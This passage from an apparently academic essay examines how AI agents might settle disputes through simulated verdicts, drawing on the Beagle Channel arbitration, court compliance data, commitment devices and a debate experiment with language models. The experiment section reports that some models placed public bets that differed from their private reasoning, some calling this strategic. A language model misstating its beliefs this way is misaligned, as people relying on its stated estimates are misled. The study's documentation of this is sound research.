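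Chile accepted the award at once, while Argentina proposed direct negotiations. On 25 January 1978, eight days before the deadline, Argentina declared the award void. It again proposed negotiations, but Chile refused to discuss anything the award had settled. Talks about related questions broke down in November. By December, 100,000 Argentine and 45,000 Chilean soldiers faced each other along the border, and both navies were near the islands.

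War seemed imminent when the Pope offered a mediator, Cardinal Antonio Samorè, and both countries accepted. On 8 January 1979 he persuaded them to withdraw their forces and reopen negotiations. The proposal let Chile keep the islands but created a demilitarised zone over the channel, which the two countries would share. A treaty signed in 1984 left the islands with Chile. Argentina had rejected an earlier settlement but accepted this one, after the two countries had nearly gone to war.

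#### The objections to the award

The Argentine Government's *Declaración de Nulidad Argentina al Laudo de su Majestad Británica de 1977* (1978) alleges six kinds of flaw in the judges' decision. Several resemble objections B might make to a simulation.

- The judges allegedly misstated Argentina's argument about the course of the channel and then rejected their own version of it. This is like running a simulation on a false account of B's forces.
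- They expressed views on other islands and on the Strait of Magellan, which the two countries hadn't submitted to them.
- They divided some islands in the channel according to which country's land they were closest to, but didn't apply the same rule to the three main islands.
- They made mistakes of geography and history, such as placing certain islands south of a branch of the channel when they lay outside it.

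In its declaration, Argentina argued that the two countries' treaties required the judges to stay within the area submitted to them, give reasons, and follow international law. It claimed that the decision did not meet these requirements, so Argentina had no duty to carry it out. A losing side can therefore present its refusal as following the agreement. B could do the same if the agreement described how the simulation should work in enough detail for B to find a breach.

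Himmelreich concludes that Argentina's declaration contained no valid legal ground for rejecting the award, but that it did point to real weaknesses. He thinks the judges' remarks about islands outside the disputed area were especially ill-advised. He also finds that the judges failed to explain clearly why they treated the three main islands differently from the smaller ones. Keesing's (1978), a digest of world news, noted that Argentina had spent nearly nine months considering the decision, which gave it ample time to look for faults.

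#### A legal verdict and a forecast

The Beagle case differs from a simulated war because the judges decided which country had the better legal claim, not which would win a war. Argentina could have accepted their reasoning and still expected to gain more by fighting. In a simulated settlement, each side's share is set by its chance of winning, so a side that accepts the forecast doesn't have this reason to fight. In this respect, the Beagle case makes simulated settlements look more fragile than they are.

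It also means that we can't tell from the declaration whether Argentina sincerely believed the award was wrong. Himmelreich mentions other reasons for wanting the islands. There were reports of oil and minerals under the nearby seabed, and states increasingly agreed that a country controls the seabed up to 200 miles from its coast. If these developments made the islands more valuable after the 1971 agreement, Argentina would have become less willing to accept an unfavorable decision.

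### How often states comply

Governments that lose territorial cases in international court usually comply with the ruling. Mitchell and Hensel (2007), in *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues*, examined every ruling on these issues by the International Court of Justice and its predecessor up to May 2007. Both sides accepted the ruling and carried it out in 28 of 29 cases, including all 16 about territory. The exception was a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a dam on the Danube, in which the court found that both countries had acted illegally.

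Democracies don't account for the result. In nine of the cases neither country was a democracy, and both complied in all nine.

In three of the 28 cases, a government went back to the court before the matter ended. El Salvador, for example, asked the court to revise a 1992 ruling on its border with Honduras because it had found documents that might affect a small part of the decision. The court refused in 2003, and the two countries have generally carried out the original ruling. The case resembles a dispute over a model, since El Salvador argued that the verdict rested on incomplete evidence. But El Salvador took its objection to the court that had issued the verdict, and it didn't renege when it lost again.

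Mitchell and Hensel's count leaves out courts that states create for a single dispute, as Argentina and Chile did. According to *Compliance and non compliance with international norms*, Latin American states took territorial disputes to arbitration about 22 times from the late nineteenth century onward and complied in only ten or eleven cases. A compliance rate of 97 percent therefore isn't a safe guide to every kind of verdict. The gap doesn't prove that a permanent court makes states more obedient, because the two figures cover different courts, regions and periods.

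Both rates also come from states that had agreed to accept a ruling or were at least under a court's authority. A government that couldn't bear to lose a territory has good reason to keep the case out of court, so the rates would probably be lower if every dispute went to a judge. AI agents would be selected in a similar way, because those least willing to accept defeat might never sign an agreement.

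A state may also comply with a ruling it thinks is wrong because refusing would harm it in other ways. *Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance*, a study of territorial arbitration, finds that governments weigh the loss of valuable land against the damage that defiance would do to their reputation at home and abroad. In the earlier arithmetic, this damage adds to the losses from fighting. If B would lose 0.10 in the fight and another 0.10 because others would no longer trust it, it would tolerate an error of 0.20 in the verdict. An agent that expected no further dealings with anyone would consider only the first 0.10.

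Powerful states may think they can withstand the damage from defying a ruling. China vowed not to comply with a 2016 ruling in favor of the Philippines on the South China Sea. *Territorial Disputes in Court*, a thesis on how powerful states respond to such rulings, still finds reason for cautious optimism that China will comply in the long run. Eventual compliance would be of limited help to A and B if they had to divide the stakes at once.

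### Language models that both expect to win

The evidence on people may not carry over to AI agents, which have no national pride and could in principle follow Bayes' rule. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured how language models judge their own chances of winning. They had ten models debate one another on six policy questions, with three rounds per debate. After writing each speech, a model placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its own chance of winning and gave its reasons.

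The two sides wrote their opening speeches at the same time. In later rounds, each could read all earlier speeches but not the one its opponent was writing. The experiment had four main versions with 60 debates in each. In one version, different models faced each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and knew that its opponent was equally capable.

| Version | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Debates ending with both sides above 75 | Cost of fighting at which two average debaters could settle |
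|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% | 0.33 |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% | 0.25 |
| Copies that could see each other's bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% | 0.24 |
| Copies that knew their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% | 0.07 |

The last column shows the result of applying the earlier condition for a peaceful division to the average closing bets. When different models faced each other, no division would have satisfied an average pair unless fighting cost each of them at least a third of the stakes.

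Prasad and Nguyen call high confidence on both sides a logical impossibility, which is a little too strong. Each model had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, and Fey and Ramsay's six-state example showed that rational agents with different information can give themselves chances that sum to 1.5. The averages are harder to explain by differences in information. One side wins each debate and the other loses, so calibrated debaters' bets would average 50 over all the debates, whatever each debater knew, and that average wouldn't rise as the debates went on. Here it rose by about ten points in three of the versions, after the models had read their opponents' arguments.

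People show a similar tendency. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65 percent on average. The debaters' estimates varied much more than the models', which suggests that they adjusted more to the particular debate.

#### When the models could see each other's bets

Making bets public had almost no effect when two copies of one model debated. The copies ended with an average bet of 74.2 when they could see each other's bets and 75.2 when they couldn't, and about a third of the debates still ended with both sides above 75. By contrast, rational agents with a common prior should reach agreement by exchanging estimates, and two copies of one model are about as close to sharing a prior as two agents are likely to get.

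One possible reason is that the models didn't treat the bets as honest. Prasad and Nguyen compared each bet with the private reasoning behind it. In the public version, when the reasoning contained a numerical estimate, the bet differed from it about 20 percent of the time, usually by being higher. Some models openly described this as a strategic choice. But when the bets were private and there was no opponent to impress, they still differed from the numerical estimate in 9 to 18 percent of cases where the reasoning contained one. It is therefore risky for A to rely on B's written reasoning to learn what B believes.

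#### When the models knew the odds

The version in which the models knew that their chance was exactly 50 percent comes closest to a simulation verdict. On average, the models accepted the figure at first, but their bets rose to seven points above it during the debate. If fighting cost each side 0.10, an average pair could still settle, because each side's bet would be within its tolerance. But the final bets varied, with a standard deviation of nine points. If they were normally distributed, a little over a third of the debaters would have ended above 60 and had reason to renege on an even split.

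Opening bets also varied widely between models. In this version, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged only 36, while GPT-4o mini averaged 57. An average of exactly 50 therefore partly reflects errors in opposite directions.

This test was easier than the one B would face. A 50 percent chance between identical opponents is obviously reasonable, and the models had no grounds to suspect a false input or a missing mechanism. No model had to accept a forecast that it would probably lose, or had a settlement to keep or reject. A direct test would give two agents a conflict and a way to simulate it, then record how far the predicted loser moved toward the simulation's verdict and whether it chose to fight.

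Prasad and Nguyen did find that changing the instructions could help. When they asked the models to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they themselves might, the average bet rose only from 67 to 70. A similar instruction helped the mock litigants, but here it mostly stopped the models from becoming more confident, and left their bets well above 50. Telling a model that it faced a highly skilled debater, when it was actually facing a copy of itself, limited the rise to about seven points.

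#### How far the results reach

The experiment can't show which individual models judged their chances well, because Prasad and Nguyen had no reliable way to decide who had won. The AI judges they used as a jury disagreed with one another, and the same judge could give different verdicts on the same debate. The side opposing the motion won about 70 percent of the time, even though Prasad and Nguyen had tried to balance the topics. A debater could reasonably have rejected this jury's verdict. The finding that models were overconfident on average still holds, because it doesn't depend on who won.

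All ten models date from early 2025 or before. They were Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic; GPT-4o mini and o3-mini from OpenAI; Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 from Google; DeepSeek's chat model and a smaller model derived from its R1; and Qwen-Max and QwQ-32B from Alibaba. The study doesn't cover the much more capable systems released since. Among the ten, Prasad and Nguyen found no link between overconfidence and a model's size, its benchmark scores, or whether it was built for extended reasoning. That gives no particular reason to expect newer models to be better calibrated, though ten models are too few to rule out an improvement.

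#### Giving way too easily

Language models can also make the opposite mistake and accept bad arguments. Prasad and Nguyen cite work by Xu and colleagues from 2023 in which models abandoned correct beliefs after a persuasive conversation, and a 2025 study by Agarwal and Khanna in which long, confident arguments led models to accept falsehoods. They also cite a 2024 study by Wilie and colleagues in which most models failed to revise their first conclusions when given contradictory information, so the same kind of system may make both mistakes.

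In a simulated settlement, an agent that yields too easily would avoid conflict but might lose a lot by doing so. Suppose a missing input has lowered B's share of the stakes under the verdict from 0.50 to 0.30. If A can talk B out of a correct objection, B loses 0.20 of the stakes. A would then have reason to work on persuasion instead of making the simulation more accurate. B's developer, expecting this, might train B to be stubborn, but B would then also reject correct verdicts.

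## Agreement terms that allow for a disputed model

A and B can't rely on each other to judge a verdict fairly once they have seen it, but before the simulation runs, they can agree on what will happen if one of them later thinks it was wrong. The strictest term requires both sides to carry out the settlement whatever they come to believe. They might bind themselves to this by changing their own code and letting the other side inspect the change.

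### Binding in advance

An agent that signs such a term may have to give up resources it thinks it could win by fighting. The argument for signing is that under a binding agreement, a model error only moves shares from one side to the other. If B's true chance of winning is 0.45 and the verdict gives it 0.30, B loses 0.15 and A gains 0.15. If B reneges, the fight that follows destroys 0.20 of the stakes.

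Without a binding promise, the average loss is the chance of a rejection times 0.20. In the earlier example with random errors in both estimates, a side that trusted only its own estimate rejected 24 percent of verdicts, which would destroy 0.048 of the stakes on average. A side that averaged its estimate with the verdict rejected 8 percent, which would destroy 0.016. These figures include only one side's rejections.

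The B that averages gains only a little from being free to renege. It gains about 0.03 in 8 percent of cases, so its expected gain before the verdict is roughly 0.0025. In those cases A ends up about 0.23 worse off, because its true chance is 0.13 below its share and it also loses 0.10 in the fight. A therefore loses about 0.018 on average from B's freedom to renege. Both would be better off if A gave B an extra 0.01 of the stakes in return for a binding promise.

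Optimism can make two sides more willing to sign an agreement to follow a simulator's verdict, even though the same optimism would wreck a settlement after the verdict. Suppose A puts its chance of winning a fight at 0.85, B puts its own at 0.45, and each expects to lose 0.10 of the disputed value by fighting. No fixed division would satisfy both. But if each trusts the simulator to be right on average, A expects the verdict to give it about 0.85 and B expects about 0.45, so each thinks the agreement is worth 0.10 more than fighting. At least one of them will get less than it expected, so the agreement has to be binding.

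### Sides that would refuse to sign

B has no reason to sign if it expects the simulator to err against it, on average, by more than its cost of fighting. B's tolerance is still 0.10, but it now applies to the average error instead of the error in one verdict. B could accept a simulator that makes large errors in both directions, but not one that always favors A by 0.15. B might expect such a bias if A's developer wrote the simulator.

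A distrustful B could commit in stages. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes agents that make partial commitments early and delay the rest until they know more. A and B could first promise to settle by some simulation, then choose the model through a procedure that neither controls. The delay is risky because either agent might use the time to commit to high demands. DiGiovanni's model assumes no private information, which leaves out one of B's main reasons for distrust.

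A side that can't survive a large loss may also refuse the simulation. Suppose B needs at least 0.15 of the stakes to keep operating. If its true chance of winning a war is 0.30 and the verdict's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, B has a 7 percent chance of getting less than it needs from the verdict. War would be far more dangerous, since B would lose everything 70 percent of the time. But if A is willing to negotiate a fixed share of 0.25, B may prefer that to the simulation.

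Litigants handle this risk with *high-low agreements*, which set a floor and a ceiling on the award before the trial. Prescott, Spier and Yoon (2014), in *Trial and Settlement*, describe a case in which a larger truck hit a pickup from behind. The pickup's driver demanded $1.3 million and the defendants offered $500,000. The jury awarded him $5.25 million, but the parties had agreed on a range of $300,000 to $1.5 million, so he received $1.5 million. In the insurance data that Prescott and colleagues studied, almost 4 percent of litigated claims ended with such an agreement in place.

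A and B could agree that B's share will be at least 0.20 and at most 0.45. This protects both from a disastrous error in the model, but B will press hardest for a high minimum if it knows it is very weak. If B's true chance of winning is 0.05, fighting is worth 0.85 to A, while the minimum leaves A with at most 0.80, so A would renege if it could.

### Revealing a secret only to a committed opponent

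A verdict may also be wrong because one side withheld information from the simulator, as B might withhold its exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies a way to make such information safe to reveal.

In their example, one country doesn't know whether its rival's army is strong or weak. The rival also has a weak point in one of two places. The first country won't attack the weak point blindly, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Inspectors sent to measure the army would also discover where the weak point is. A strong rival may therefore refuse inspection, even though proof of its strength would win it a better settlement, and the two may go to war.

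DiGiovanni and Clifton let each agent choose a *commitment device*, a rule that determines what the agent reveals and does, depending on the other agent's device. In the two-agent version of their proof, the device works as follows:

1. If the other agent has chosen the matching device, reveal all private information to it.
2. Then carry out the plan that both devices prescribe for those facts.
3. If the other agent has chosen a different device, reveal nothing and punish it as severely as possible.

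An agent that chooses a different device faces the punishment without learning the other side's secrets, so it can't expect to do better than it would by joining the plan. B could reveal its exploit only after A had committed to counting it in the settlement and to leaving the vulnerability unrepaired until B had received its share.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the agents can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium, as long as each agent, given what it privately knows, expects at least as much as it would get under punishment. This includes efficient outcomes in which nobody fights. The earlier argument that bargaining must carry some risk of war assumed that a weak side could pretend to be strong. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's setting, an agent can withhold its private information but can't falsify it, and the other agent cooperates only if that information is revealed.

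The theorem assumes a common prior, so it doesn't cover disputes that come from different priors. It also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because the equilibria it covers can include ones in which the agents fight.

#### Building the device

A device that cooperates only with an exact match would reject another device that behaves identically but has different code. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that checks what the other program does. Two programs that simulate each other could run forever, so each has a small probability, ε, of cooperating without checking. Another program can exploit this, but only slightly. If the highest possible payoff is 1 and ε is 0.01, an agent can gain at most about 0.02 by using a different program.

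Showing B's code to A could reveal B's secrets before A has committed. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the agents put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can only report what the devices decide. If a copy tries to send out anything the other side's device refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the transparency and commitment abilities their framework needs. They also doubted that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

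### Holding back part of the verdict

A and B may have no way to bind themselves. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares an arbitrator, whose decisions are binding, with a mediator, who can only make recommendations. In its model, the best mediator prevents as many wars as the arbitrator, even though agreeing to arbitration in advance is less demanding than agreeing to each settlement a mediator might propose.

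Suppose each side is strong with probability 0.40 and weak otherwise, and only that side knows which it is. War destroys 0.20 of the stakes. A strong side expects to get 0.60 of the stakes from fighting a weak one and 0.40 from fighting another strong one. Each side privately reports its strength and may lie.

In this case, the best arbitrator gives a strong side 0.575 of the stakes against a weak one and divides them evenly between equals. If both sides claim to be strong, it lets them fight 62.5 percent of the time, which discourages weak sides from making the claim. The overall probability of war is 10 percent. The arrangement wouldn't work without enforcement, because a strong side offered 0.575 would infer that its rival was weak and fight for 0.60.

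The best mediator sometimes conceals the rival's weakness. When a strong side faces a weak one, the mediator offers the strong side 0.60 three quarters of the time and 0.50 otherwise. The mediator also recommends an even split to two strong sides whenever it doesn't let them fight. A strong side offered 0.50 therefore thinks its rival is equally likely to be strong or weak, so it expects 0.50 from fighting and has no reason to refuse. The strong side still averages 0.575 against a weak rival, and the probability of war is still 10 percent.

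A simulator could imitate this mediator by announcing shares without explaining them. But it would sometimes have to withdraw and let two strong sides fight, because otherwise weak sides would have more reason to lie. It would also have to keep its inputs secret, so B would find it hard to check a verdict it thought was wrong. The method hides facts from sides that trust the process, and does little for a side that disputes the model itself.

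### Correcting the verdict and sharing the savings

If the simulator has a known bias, such as a tendency to exaggerate imbalances, A and B can agree to correct for it before anyone announces the verdict. They should choose the correction formula before the run, when neither knows which of them it will help. Once they have seen a raw figure of 0.30, B will want to raise it to 0.40, as in the earlier example, and A will oppose the change.

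Each side can still argue for a formula that suits it. The correction pulls the verdict toward the usual chance of winning, which depends on the comparison group. If B has the smaller fleet, A can argue for comparing B with other small fleets, which might win only 35 percent of the time. The same formula then gives B a share of 0.325 instead of 0.40. If the simulator needed no correction, raising B's share from 0.30 to 0.40 would use up all of A's tolerance.

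Random errors will remain, so each side's share needs to exceed what it expects from fighting by some margin. If the share equals the verdict, this margin is the side's cost of fighting. Suppose that cost is 0.04 for A and 0.16 for B. With the same random errors as before, and both sides averaging their estimates with the verdict, A would reject about 29 percent of the time and B about 1 percent. They could instead split equally the 0.20 they save by not fighting. A would then get 0.76 and B 0.24, so each would have a margin of 0.10 and would reject about 8 percent of the time.

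This term gives both sides a reason to understate what a war would cost them. If A convinced everyone that fighting would cost it nothing, its share would rise to 0.78. A could also actually lower its costs by preparing for war, which would be wasteful if the settlement held.

### Audits and deposits

Equal audit rights would give A and B the same access to the model, the same computing budget, and a shared log of every check. A could use the log to see whether B found five faults in 100 checks or in 250. Both sides would also report faults before anyone repaired them, so B couldn't raise its share by correcting only the errors that hurt it.

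Audits are best at finding faulty computations and false inputs, which one side can demonstrate to the other. The wrong maize variety in Malawi's drought model was one such error. But an audit can also be used to spy, because if A checks how the model treats B's exploit, A learns the exploit. Copies of the agents in a secure box could do the checking and report only the faults, but a report might still reveal a secret if the fault concerned one.

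A deposit that B loses if its challenge fails would discourage bluffing. Suppose a successful challenge would raise B's share by 0.10, and the reviewer mistakenly accepts one bluff in ten. A deposit above about 0.011 then makes bluffing unprofitable. If B expected its evidence to succeed 70 percent of the time, it would still challenge with a deposit of up to 0.23. But the deposit wouldn't deter B if it was honestly mistaken about its evidence, and it might keep B from challenging if it was right but couldn't reveal its proof.

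An agent may also be willing to lose its deposit in exchange for a delay. If A expects to gain 0.05 by repairing a flaw during the review, it comes out ahead even after losing a deposit of 0.02. The agreement should therefore limit how long a review can take and forbid changes during it. A neutral party should keep any lost deposits, because the side defending the verdict would otherwise profit from withholding evidence that supported a challenge.

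The agents could also place deposits that they would lose by reneging. A deposit of 0.10 would raise the error B tolerates from 0.10 to 0.20. A side that trusted only its own estimate would then reject 8 percent of verdicts instead of 24 percent. Deposits give agents that can't fully bind themselves some of the benefit of a binding promise, provided that someone else holds the money.

### A second model or a small battle

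Running a second model can reduce errors that come from the first model's design. Suppose the two models have independent errors of the same size and the settlement uses the average of their results. A side that gives the average its proper weight will reject it less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for a single model. A side that trusts only its own estimate will still reject the average about 21 percent of the time.

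The agents should choose the second model and the averaging rule before the first run. If B could ask for a second verdict and keep the better of the two, its average share would rise from 0.30 to about 0.36 without any change in its true chance. Even a model chosen in advance could be unsuitable if one side had privately tested it and knew it favored that side. If both models leave out the same mechanism, averaging them will not correct the omission.

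A limited real battle could reveal a mechanism that every model has missed, but small battles give little information about probabilities. Suppose B claims a 0.45 chance of winning and the model's estimate is 0.30. If B won five of ten battles, the odds favoring B's figure over the model's would rise by a factor of only about 2.3. Telling the two figures apart would take about forty battles. If each were a hundredth the size of the war and did a hundredth of the damage, together they would destroy 0.08 of the stakes, compared with 0.20 for the war itself.

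Either side could also manipulate the test. A might commit far more of its forces to a small battle than it could spare in a war. B might hold back an exploit that works only once, lose the battle, and remain convinced that it would win the war. A battle could also escalate into the war it was meant to prevent.

If none of these checks settles the dispute, the agents might still agree to avoid the worst outcomes. Macé and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, agents that can verify each other's commitments have an incentive to adopt strategies that guarantee each of them an outcome no worse than its least preferred efficient one. This guarantee doesn't help in the running example, because B's worst peaceful division gives it nothing, while war is worth 0.20 to it. The guarantee would rule out war if both sides would rather surrender completely than fight. With the odds at 0.70 for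 A and 0.30 for B, the losses from fighting would have to exceed 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B.

### Betting on the disagreement

A and B could also let later evidence decide how much each of them gets. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties with different beliefs who share a machine that acts for both. The machine's policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy would be better for both parties, judging each party's prospects by its own beliefs. Critch proves that such a policy must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It must also give each party a priority proportional to

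> starting weight × probability that the party gave to what the machine has observed.

The party that predicts the observations better gains influence over what the machine does. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 27 (90 percent of 30). An even split would give each 20. A robot that kept their priorities fixed would leave at least one of them worse off than this bet does.

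Suppose A and B share a machine that will divide the stakes after ten small contests. A thinks the simulator predicts 90 percent of such contests correctly, and B thinks it predicts 50 percent correctly. Each correct prediction multiplies A's priority relative to B's by 1.8, and each wrong one divides it by 5. If they start equal, A ends with the higher priority if the simulator gets at least eight right. Both are happy to take this bet, because A puts the chance of eight or more at 93 percent and B puts the chance of seven or fewer at 95 percent.

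The proof assumes that the parties have common knowledge of each other's posteriors, which Critch calls critical. They must already have learned what they can from each other's views and still disagree. By Aumann's theorem, rational agents can be in this position only if their priors differ, the case that conditional disclosure doesn't cover. If B's doubts come from private information instead, A should treat B's willingness to bet as a warning.

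Critch leaves other problems open. Parties might misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without an agreement. A Pareto optimal policy also might not give each party as much as it could get by walking away. Once the machine has seen a red cake, Bob gets nothing and has good reason to renege if he can.

The larger difficulty for a simulated settlement is that the agents disagree about a war they hope never to fight. Suppose B agrees with A that the simulator is right about small contests 90 percent of the time, but thinks it would fail in a full war. A and B then give the same probability to every result they will see, so their priorities never change, however many contests they hold.

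They could bet on the war itself, but that would make war more attractive. Spier and Prescott (2019), in *Contracting on Litigation*, find this effect in a model of lawsuits in which the parties disagree about the likely award and can sign contracts that depend on it. Each party expects to profit from what it sees as the other's mistake, so fewer cases settle. Judged by a single true probability, the parties gain nothing overall from the contract, and they still have to pay for the trial.

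Suppose A gives itself a 0.70 chance of winning a war and B gives itself 0.45. They can keep the peace by giving A between 0.60 and 0.65 of the stakes. Now they add a bet that applies only if they fight. A puts up 62.5 percent of the pot, B puts up the rest, and the winner of the war takes it all. Each expects a profit of 7.5 percent of the pot. If the pot is larger than a third of the disputed stakes, no peaceful division will satisfy both of them.
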